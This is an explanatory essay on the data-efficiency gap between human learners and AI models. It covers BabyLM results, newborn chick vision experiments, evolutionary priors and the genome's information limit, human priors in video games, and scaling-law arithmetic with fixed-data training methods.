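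*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* is more cautious. It says that deaf or blind people do much worse on language tasks, although their ability to solve unfamiliar problems is often normal.

This is strong evidence that the volume of sensory data doesn't explain human intelligence. The senses could still contribute a lot, because a blind child touches, moves and handles things, and that small amount of data could supply most of what anyone needs to learn about objects and causes. Byrnes adds that if we count what a child sees, we should also count the pictures used to train the leading models. Bits are evidently a bad unit for comparing learners. It is more informative to give learners the same experience and compare what each learns from it.

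### A child's ration of text

BabyLM, an annual competition now in its fourth year, does this for language. Researchers train a model on at most 100 million words, which The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes as closer to what a person might encounter in their first 13 years. A smaller division allows at most 10 million. The standard 100-million-word collection for the 2025 round contained 29 million words from transcripts of conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia, and the rest from recorded dialogue.

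The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other differs from it slightly and is not, as with "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 0.5. Bazin and colleagues collected the best results:

| Learner | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
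|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 0.75 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 0.80 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 0.81 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 0.86 |
| One adult | – | about 0.9 |
| Twenty adults' answers combined | – | 0.96 |

So the best model trained on a child-sized supply of text comes close to one adult, and it isn't obvious that more data would help it much on this test. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Meta Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. Learning the grammar that BLiMP covers therefore requires almost none of the extra text behind the 100,000-fold difference in reading.

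The learning method also matters. GPT-2 learns by predicting the next word, while ELC-BERT learns by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. ELC-BERT scored higher with a tenth of the text. Part of that lead may reflect extra computation, because the early rounds let entrants train on the text as many times as they liked. Even so, a change of algorithm that people thought of within a few years more than made up for a tenfold difference in data.

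The models do much worse on harder grammar. To turn "the dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, although "is" comes first. Doing this correctly requires understanding how the phrases nest. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2, trained on 10 million words, scored 0.65 on a set of constructions that linguists chose because children rarely hear them. It barely beat chance at forming questions, and increasing the training text to 50 million words did not help. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five.

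Charpentier and colleagues also found that the models did worse than people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. They gave an award to a study of whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

Even this comparison gives the machine some advantages. Since 2025 the rules have allowed roughly ten passes through the text, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers defended repetition by arguing that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from it. Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified this as an account of how children acquire grammar. In a discussion of game-playing programs, Byrnes makes the related objection that people stop attending to the outside world while they replay a memory, so replay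 takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it.

The child has advantages too, since words come with sights, gestures and people who respond, and the child may inherit some readiness for language. One BabyLM division offered 2.9 million images with its text. Its single entry in 2025 scored below the organisers' own baseline models, though the organisers suspect that the way they supplied the images held it back. The kind of text seems to make little difference. GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. Ordering text from simple to complex has not reliably helped either.

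BabyLM trains language models on roughly as many words as a child hears, although the models and children start with different priors. It therefore supports the premise that machines learn language less efficiently than children, but doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the algorithm.

### Chicks and networks in the same box

Researchers can control an animal's experience much more tightly than a child's. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University hatches chicks in darkness and raises each one alone in a chamber where two walls are display screens. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses one of these experiments for comparison. In that experiment, 35 chicks spent their first week seeing only one object, a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one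 screen showed that object, often from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object. Chicks prefer the object they grew up with, so a chick passed a trial if it spent more time near that object than near the unfamiliar one.

The chicks recognised their object from all 11 new ranges of viewpoint, even though turning one of these objects could change the image more than swapping it for the other object.

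The researchers then rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine, moved a virtual camera around it, and trained artificial networks from scratch, without labels, on what the camera recorded. Pandey and colleagues recorded 10,000 images for each of the four conditions in which the chicks had grown up, and found that the networks developed the same recognition skills as the chicks. Networks that learned from the order of the images also tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

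Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, ran the same kind of test on vision transformers. These networks start with no built-in assumptions about how images are laid out and have a reputation for needing enormous amounts of data. A simple training rule made the network's descriptions of images seen less than a third of a second apart more alike, and its descriptions of other images less alike. After training on 80,000 images, the transformers did as well as the chicks or better.

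Pandey and colleagues suggest that an animal's visual system learns from about ten images a second. At that rate, 80,000 images is about two and a quarter hours of footage, and a newborn that is awake half the time would process 430,000 images in its first day, or 3 million in a week. The transformers went through their 80,000 images 100 times, which makes 8 million viewings. If the suggested rate is right, they trained on far fewer different views than a chick gets in its first week, but processed between two and three times as many images in total.

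The comparison with chicks has an important weakness. To get an answer out of a trained network, the researchers fitted a simple classifier on top of it, using thousands of images labelled with the object's name, whereas the chicks had no labels. When the researchers used a classifier that needed no labels, the network still beat chance, but that is a weaker result than matching the chicks. The networks also learned from images in a fixed order, while a chick decides where to look.

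That last difference may matter. In related experiments, reinforcement-learning agents moved around a virtual chamber and, like chicks, came to prefer the object they had grown up with. But they tended to recognise it only from familiar angles, while almost all the chicks recognised it from new ones. The evidence for parity is therefore limited to one narrow task in learning to see, and does not extend to a complete animal that has to gather its own experience and act on it.

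### Learning one more skill

Comparisons with chicks and small children are about learning from scratch. How much data a learner needs to pick up one more skill after broad training is a separate question, and a machine that needs a lot of data to learn from scratch could need little at that stage.

Patel thinks machines are slow at both. For each skill they want a model to have, AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts to write sample answers and marking criteria and to explain their reasoning. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook exercise once or twice. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. Patel therefore argues that even if the trillions of tokens in a model's early training only make up for what evolution gave people, that can't explain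 why each further skill takes so much expert work and practice.

This is evidence of how much data companies use, which may be well above the minimum a model needs. The 2026 essay points out that developers have had little financial reason to use less. A company that sells a model to millions of people also wants it to be reliable on every variant of a task, so it may buy a thousand examples when fifty would have been enough to train a passable beginner.

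Sutskever makes the broader claim that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to tasks they haven't practised. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but to a greater degree.

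Sutskever then uses mathematics and coding to separate the effect of the learning algorithm from that of inherited abilities. People might see and move well because their ancestors needed to for hundreds of millions of years, but those ancestors didn't write software. Sutskever concludes that if people still learn to program quickly and reliably, they probably "have just better machine learning, period". He agrees that models are already better than the average person at mathematics and coding, but his claim is about how they learn.

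The argument rules out an inherited talent for programming in particular, but not inherited abilities that programming relies on, such as a sense of cause and effect or of one thing being inside another. It also doesn't account for the years of childhood and school before a person's first program. Sutskever supports the claim about models with analogies and anecdotes, such as a coding assistant that fixes one bug by bringing back another. He gives no measurement of how much practice a person and a trained model each need to learn the same new thing.

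The best reply is that trained models often do learn new things from very little. A model can pick up a pattern from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, without any change to its parameters. According to the 2026 essay, a leading model will often use an invented notation correctly after seeing a single example. It can also work with an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once, and it adopts a codebase's conventions within a session. The essay compares this to a child who already knows about animals and horses and needs to hear "zebra" only once. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* adds the case of models that learn an unknown language from a book, and concludes that in like-for-like comparisons networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people.

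Both sides describe real cases. A page of text is enough to specify a new notation, which mostly rearranges ideas the model already has. But the skills for which companies hire hundreds of experts, such as drafting a securities filing to a professional standard, involve many small judgements that nobody has written down in one place. People seem to learn these by working alongside a colleague for a few months. The context window has so far been a poor substitute for that experience, partly because a model loses what it learns there once the text is gone, unless someone saves it or trains it into the parameters.

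Models also need a lot of training before they can do quick learning of this kind. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing BabyLM entries on GLUE with prompts alone, instead of training them further on each task, but concluded that models with so little training data do not develop a robust ability to learn in context. They cite earlier work in which the internal machinery for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. By Patel's count, that is 12 to 25 times all the language a person meets by adulthood, and children learn new words from single examples long before adulthood.

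## How much of the gap did evolution fill in advance?

A two-year-old can learn a word from one example, but does so with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. If evolution did much of the learning in advance, then counting only the words a child has heard, or the hours a teenager has driven, leaves out most of the relevant data. AI might then need a better starting point more than a better learning algorithm.

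### Evolution as pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns from trillions of tokens of text. The argument from evolution compares this stage to the history of a species, and the shorter training that follows to one animal's life. On this view, a newborn corresponds to a pretrained model rather than to a network with random parameters.

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, an animal changes the connections in its brain in response to experience. In the outer loop, animals that behave more successfully leave more offspring, so the genes that shaped their brains spread. The outer loop has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals. An AI system that starts from random parameters has to make up for both loops, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would describe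 its training about as accurately as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on labelled examples.

Young animals provide the best evidence. A colt can walk within hours, and a spider can hunt as soon as it hatches. Deer mice dig burrows typical of their own species even when foster mothers of another species raise them. These animals have had too little experience to have learned these skills, even with a very good learning algorithm. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome.

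Natural selection often favours animals that are born with most of the skill they will need. Suppose two species reach the same level of skill as adults, but one starts life at 98% of that level and the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. More of the first species' young will survive the month. Selection favours learning when it eventually leads to a higher level of skill, usually because the surroundings change faster than the species can evolve. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

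This argument fits people poorly. Zador partly acknowledges this, calling humans an outlier that spends perhaps more time learning than any other animal. The colt and the spider show that evolution can supply finished skills, but we can infer little from them about how much of a ten-year-old's language or arithmetic evolution supplied.

### What fits in a genome

The main objection is that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained brain. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts its size at 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for the parameters of a leading model. But 3 gigabytes allows a whole byte for each base, the "letter" of DNA. There are only four kinds of base, so each one carries 2 bits:

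3 × 10⁹ bases × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

The correction makes the objection four times stronger. Even if the genome described only the brain, its 750 megabytes would provide just one bit for every 25,000 of the brain's 150 trillion synapses.

Zador calculates how much information it would take to list every connection in a brain with 10¹¹ neurons. Identifying one neuron takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without recording how strong each connection is. But the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a list of its targets would fit in a few kilobytes, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

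A human genome therefore can't contain anything like a trained network's parameters, so it has to contain rules for growing a brain. Short rules can specify large structures. For example, an instruction to connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours is enough for a grid of any size. The cortex seems to repeat one basic circuit many times, which a genome would need to describe only once. Genes can also determine when each part of the brain matures, how fast its connections change (the role of the 0.02 in the car-journey program), and what counts as a reward.

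Inherited wiring of this sort can guide learning without containing what the animal learns. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest. The ability to make maps is innate, but each map depends on the place. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when first shown them, then learn to recognise individuals.

Patel concludes that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, while the equivalent of training the parameters still happens within a lifetime. He made the same case to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in October 2025. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a written commentary on their conversation, Karpathy agreed that DNA is a miraculous feat of compression and that it contains learning algorithms.

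However, a small genome can save a learner a lot of data. For example, a vision network that applies one edge detector across the whole image relies on an assumption that takes only a few lines of code. So the arithmetic rules out a large inherited store of facts, but not a short and very useful prior. Sutskever told Patel that evolution has provided "a small amount of the most useful information possible".

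Zador suspects that the genome's small size is an advantage, because rules that have to fit in a small genome are more likely to be general. There is little evidence for this. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than a person's, which shows that ours could have been bigger, but not that evolution kept it small because that helped the brain.

The genome limit also shows that the claim that evolution explains the gap can mean two things. Evolution could have supplied knowledge of the world, such as the expectation that objects are solid, or a better way of learning. People who believe the brain has a superior learning algorithm are proposing the second. To separate the two, researchers need to change what a learner knows without changing how it learns.

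### Taking a player's knowledge away

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this with people in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, collects a key and opens a door. They told players nothing about the goal. They then made versions of the game that removed familiar visual cues but kept the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version.

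| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background texture disguises platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead: enemies look like coins, the key like spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised platforms and ladders, no two of them alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
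| Plain blocks, hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

Nearly all players of the original game went to the key before the door, because they knew what a key is for. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did so. But the single changes that hurt players most stopped them from using more general knowledge, namely that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike. With every visual cue masked, players wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay to get people to finish, and many players said they could solve the game only by memorising it.

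To check whether the new textures had simply made the screen harder for any learner to process, Dubey and colleagues gave a reinforcement-learning agent similar versions of a smaller game. Plain blocks, decoys and disguised platforms made no significant difference to the agent, because it started with no expectations about them. But it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its vision network has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

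Even in the hardest version, players could still rely on much of what they knew, such as that things fall down and that the left arrow moves the character left. Changing only the direction of gravity, or only the arrow keys, raised the average time to about three minutes. The researchers also built a version that combined the masked cues with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely hard to finish even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

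People who had lost most of their visual knowledge were still more than 60 times as efficient as this 2018 agent. In a smaller game, people made about 3,000 inputs a minute, and at that rate 20 minutes is 60,000 inputs. The agent needed about 4 million to solve the smaller game, and the full game was too large for it. People's lead might come from the knowledge they kept or from a better learning algorithm, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

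The experiment also doesn't separate inherited knowledge from knowledge learned in childhood, such as that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire these kinds of knowledge in order of their importance in the game. Infants have a basic notion of an object by two months and group similar things together by three to five months, but don't recognise particular objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. The most useful priors appear early enough for evolution to be a plausible source, although a two-month-old has already had a lot of visual experience to learn from.

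Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 players assumed that a character who looked like a princess was the goal and walked straight to it, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found prizes hidden along the way.

### Giving a machine the same knowledge

The opposite experiment gives a machine human-like assumptions and measures how fast it learns. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues built such an agent, EMPA, and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games (*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, 2021). Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, with the colours shuffled between players, so nobody could tell a key from an enemy by sight. People still typically learned a game within a few minutes, or several hundred actions.

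EMPA assumes from the start that the world consists of objects belonging to classes. Objects of one class behave alike, and some of them move, chase or flee. Objects affect one another only on contact, for example by pushing, destroying or picking each other up. A game ends when the number of some kind of object reaches zero. EMPA isn't given the rules of any particular game. It considers possible sets of rules, keeps those that best explain its observations, and uses the most likely one to predict the results of its actions. If it hasn't yet learned what happens when two kinds of object touch, it plans a way to find out.

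For games with ten classes of object, Tsividis and colleagues count more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible rulebooks. That is an enormous number, but

log₂(3.6 × 10³⁷) ≈ 125

so 125 well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to single out one rulebook. A few hundred actions can supply that much information. A learner that starts from raw pixels, and doesn't yet know that the world contains objects, has far more to rule out.

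EMPA's learning efficiency, which combined how many levels it won with how few steps it took, was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. It beat people on about two-thirds of them. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm without any of this knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game called *Bait*, where the player must push boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two and had not finished the others after a million. It also touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them, whereas people and EMPA learned to after only a few encounters.

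This is impressive evidence for the power of priors, but the conditions were unusually favourable. EMPA received a list of the objects and their positions, so it never had to learn to see. Its rulebooks were also written in a restricted form of the language the games were programmed in, so the right rulebook, or one close to it, was nearly always among those it considered. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that match its assumptions less closely.

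EMPA's success also depended on exploration and planning, not just built-in knowledge. With random exploration instead of planned exploration, or with parts of its planner removed, it failed to win any levels in many games, about as many as Double DQN. These components rely on the same assumptions about objects and goals as the prior, so it is hard to separate the prior from the algorithm. The experiment shows that a good prior and deliberate planning together can match human speed in a small world, but not that an ordinary learning algorithm could do so with the prior alone.

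### Manufacturing a head start

People wrote EMPA's assumptions by hand, which would be hard to do for the whole world. Researchers have also tried to produce useful starting points automatically. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) imitates the two loops that Zador describes. Each network inherits a set of starting parameters and trains briefly on a task. The networks that do best after training become parents. Like animals, they don't pass on what they learned; their offspring inherit the parents' starting parameters plus some random noise.

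The networks had to learn facts such as "a canary can fly" and "a fish can swim". After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks still couldn't do the task without training, but they learned it in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. So an outer loop such as evolution can make networks learn faster without improving their performance before training.

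That tenfold gain was expensive. If each generation contained 100 networks, as the description of the method suggests, and each trained for 100 passes, evolution used

4,000 × 100 × 100 = 40 million passes

to save each later learner about 1,450. It would take nearly 28,000 later learners to repay the cost. A species with billions of members can spread the expense of evolution over all of them.

The study is a weak model of biology. *eLife* published it but judged its evidence "incomplete". One reviewer objected that the networks inherit every parameter, though real genomes are far too small for that. The reviewer also noted that the networks evolved on a single task, whereas evolution prepares animals for many. The faster learning was on that same task, so we don't know whether the head start would help with a new one. A second reviewer pointed out that the method closely resembles earlier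 techniques for finding good starting parameters.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tested a more general head start for language models. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state according to the states of their neighbours. The researchers used 12-by-12 grids with ten possible states per cell, and generated a new random rule for each sequence. They trained models to predict how the grids would develop, then trained them on ordinary text. The grids contain no words or facts, so a model can predict them only by working out the hidden rule from earlier in the sequence.

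After just 164 million tokens of this, the models needed less text to reach a given level than models that started from scratch. They learned 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, counting the automaton tokens, and ended with 4–6% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Training first on automata even worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of real text. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. Resetting those layers before the text training removed more of the advantage than resetting any other part of the model.

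These results fit well with the genome limit. A program for generating random automata is short, so a very small amount of inherited information could in principle produce a great deal of useful practice. Models of computer code gained most from simpler automata and models of web text from more complex ones, so matching the practice to the task also mattered.

But the improvement is tiny compared with the gap it would have to explain. In the largest experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 98 billion tokens of text. Learning 1.6 times faster reduces that to about 61 billion, which is still around 300 times the language a person encounters by adulthood. Gains on reasoning were also modest. With 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, models with the head start solved 37.9% of the problems, compared with 36.6% for models without it. Lee and colleagues found that the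 speed advantage grew with training, but they have not tested the method on the trillions of tokens that leading models use.

Leading models have another kind of head start, because people wrote the text they train on. Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, says AI developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, since their systems learn by imitating people instead of by evolving. Human writing is full of the objects, causes and intentions that people's brains are good at noticing. A language model therefore gets some of the results of evolution indirectly, but it still needs far more text than a child does.

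### Skills too recent to inherit

The games in these experiments consist of objects that move, block, chase and collide. Animals have had to deal with such things for hundreds of millions of years, so inherited priors should help most in games. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and computer programming is less than a century old. Sutskever therefore based his case for a better learning algorithm on mathematics and coding.

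Zador's account gives it some indirect support. Zador finds no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks, and thinks language and reasoning may have been fairly easy additions to much older machinery. If so, people do mathematics with machinery that evolved for other purposes, and it must be general enough to handle tasks very different from the ones it evolved for. The small size of the genome would also lead us to expect such generality.

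General abilities could still consist largely of inherited priors, such as the sense of cause and effect that programming relies on. The skills people find difficult also suggest that inheritance matters. Children learn to see and walk without lessons, but need years of schooling to become good at arithmetic. Moravec, whom Zador quotes, called abstract thought "a new trick" that people have not yet mastered. A superior all-purpose learning algorithm alone would not easily explain why people find arithmetic so much harder than vision, which takes far more computation.

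Priors therefore probably explain much of the human advantage in tasks that resemble the world our ancestors lived in, including driving and most video games. They can help only indirectly in mathematics and programming, so a better learning algorithm could explain more of the advantage there. But none of these experiments separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of a student's earlier schooling.

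## Could bigger models or more computation close the gap?

A large network usually needs less text than a small one to reach the same accuracy, and developers can train a network on the same text many times. So AI companies might close part of the gap with people by building larger models or using more computation, without finding a new principle of learning. Size is the obvious place to start, because by a simple count the brain has fifteen to thirty times as many connections as the largest models.

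### What the scaling law allows

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models in 2022. It takes its name from Chinchilla, a larger model that they then trained according to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, since nothing can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results of training runs. The exponents α and β determine how quickly each kind of extra loss shrinks as N and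 D grow.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this formula to argue that size can't explain why people need so little data. Patel calculates that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data as an ordinary one.

The calculation starts from a model that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer who doubles the model has to halve the text. At the best balance, making the model 1% larger helps exactly as much as giving up 1% of the text hurts, which means

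α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The loss from limited size is therefore β/α times the loss from limited data, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Now let the model grow without limit. The loss from limited size disappears, so the developer can cut the data until the loss from limited data has grown to the old total. If D′ is the new amount of data, then

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D′ = D × (1 + β/α)^(−1/β)

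With Hoffmann's constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, the infinite model needs 8.5 times less data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that those constants were wrong because Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. They recovered 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. With their constants, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, the figure falls to 7.1.

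Most of the saving arrives long before the model is infinite:

| Increase in parameters | Data saving, original constants | Data saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 30 times | 4.9 times | 4.5 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model would need about 190 billion tokens to match it. That is still more than 900 times the 200 million tokens a person encounters by adulthood, and Chinchilla was far weaker than the models of 2026. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

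The limit of seven or eight applies only to models that start from the best balance of size and data. Companies often train small models on much more text than that balance requires, because small models are cheaper to run. If a company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, most of the model's avoidable loss comes from its small size, and by the corrected formula an infinite model could match it with about 170 times less data. But most of that saving comes from undoing the company's choice of a small model, and the infinite model would still need about 90 billion tokens, roughly 450 times a person's total.

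Patel also says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. This is true for the constants researchers have measured, but not for all possible constants. If α and β are equal, the limit is 2^(1/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.35, 32 when β is 0.2, and 1,024 when β is 0.1. A training method that changed the exponents could therefore change the conclusion.

The calculation also assumes that the formula holds far outside the range that Hoffmann's team tested. Their models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A child's brain has hundreds of thousands of synapses for every token it hears. Hoffmann's team came closest to this ratio in a handful of runs with more than 2.5 parameters per token, and the formula failed there. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five worst of these runs out of their fit because the losses were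 up to 70% higher than those of models that used similar computation. Nobody knows why the losses were so high. The formula is therefore unreliable when data is scarce, but these models did worse than it predicted, so its failure doesn't support the idea that size alone could make up for the lack of data.

### Reading the same text again

The formula treats every token as new, but a developer who runs out of text can train on it again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as training on the same number of new tokens. The benefit of further passes drops quickly.

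Repeating the training text eventually makes a model worse at predicting other text, because it starts to memorise accidental details of the text it was trained on. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues gave models 200 million tokens, about as many as a person meets by adulthood, and placed no limit on computation. With the usual training settings, too many passes over the data raised the loss. Too many parameters also raised it, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

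Their remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so that only patterns that keep recurring in the data stay strong. The best strength for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With it, larger models again outperformed smaller ones, even with seven parameters for every token.

But the benefit of size soon levelled off. Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large model trained this way would make the data go 2.29 times as far as the usual recipe does. The 1.4-billion-parameter model they trained already reached 2.09 times. These figures don't replace the limit of seven or eight, because the recipe they are measured against was already using its best model size and number of passes. They do suggest that making a single model bigger would have gained little more on this much text.

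Combining several models helped more. Networks that start from different random parameters make different mistakes, and averaging their predictions cancels some of them. Combining five models with 1.4 billion parameters each helped as much as having 3.75 times as much data, and the estimated limit for this approach was 5.17 times. The researchers also trained one small model on text generated by eight models of its own size, and it kept 83% of the improvement. A learner may need a lot of capacity while it learns and much less afterwards.

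Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested the shape of the Chinchilla formula when text is scarce. Because the formula simply adds its two kinds of loss together, it implies that extra text helps small and large models equally. Xu's team trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens, and found that extra text helped the large ones more. They proposed a formula in which size and data interact:

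L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

U is the number of different tokens, however often the model reads them, and ρ sets how sharply the scarcer resource limits the model. The researchers fitted both formulas to the runs on up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the runs on 400 million. The new formula's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's.

If large models benefit more than small ones from extra text, extra size helps less when there is little text. The correction therefore makes it harder to explain a child's efficiency by the size of the brain. But it rests on small experiments, in which the largest model had 1.4 billion parameters.

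### Changing the text between readings

Models memorise text less easily when it looks different each time. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Repeating the text unchanged soon stopped helping and then made the model worse. Altering the text on each pass helped, and combining alterations helped most. Xu and colleagues hid random words in some of the training text, on top of strong weight decay, and estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much data.

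Other researchers had reported that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words, get much more out of repeated text than ordinary models do. Xu's team found that this advantage came mostly from using too little weight decay in the ordinary model. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42.

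Another option, which takes more computation, is to generate new text based on the old. Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They searched a collection of text for pairs of documents on similar subjects and trained a model to write one document of each pair when given the other. They then used the model to generate new documents for the training set. The new documents keep the subject but change the angle or style, so a second model trains on the same idea in several forms.

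Yang's team trained models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. On question-answering tests, the method produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much genuine text would have produced. The generated documents contain no new facts about the world, because they come from the same collection. They help because ordinary training processes each document separately and misses much of what related documents have in common. The method needs extra computation to find pairs of related documents, train the model that writes the new documents, and generate the text.

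### A contest with fixed data

In February 2026, a research group called Q Labs turned the problem into a competition, *NanoGPT Slowrun*. Every entrant gets the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Some divisions limit computing time, but the main one has almost no limit.

The opening entry took 47 minutes on eight H100 chips, cost about $12, and reached a loss of 3.402. By late April the record in the unlimited division was 3.001, from a run that used about 350 times as much chip time. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) lowered the loss to 2.987 in June. A model with a loss of 3.402 is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 30 equally likely tokens each time, and a loss of 2.987 reduces that number to about 20.

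Mandal and colleagues trained five networks of 1.8 billion parameters for 192 passes each over the training text. Every two passes, they raised the learning rate (the size of each correction), then lowered it and saved a copy. Each new copy learned partly from the text and partly from the previous copy's predictions. The final system combines the predictions of many saved copies, giving more weight to those that correct one another's mistakes.

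They estimate that the usual recipe would need 12.9 times as much text to reach the same loss. This is the largest gain in these experiments, and the entrants achieved it in about four months. More computation alone would not have been enough, because the usual recipe gets worse after too many passes over the same text. The entrants needed better methods to make use of the computation, so some of the apparent need for more computing power is a need for better algorithms.

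The winning system still performs poorly by human standards. It answered 49% of the questions on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, where guessing gets 25%. A thirteen-year-old, who has encountered slightly more language than the contest allows, would presumably do much better, but has also had science lessons and thirteen years of seeing the world. The method also takes a lot of computation to use, because every saved copy has to run each time the system predicts a token. And nobody has shown that a thirteenfold gain at 100 million tokens would hold at the trillions that leading models use, where there is less left to learn from any one document.

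### Networks far larger than their data

The essayist Gwern thinks all these experiments may be too small to show the effect of size. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, first drafted in 2024, proposes that brains learn well because they are enormous compared with the data they receive and make large, disruptive changes as they learn. An artificial network trained the same way might no longer follow the Chinchilla curve.

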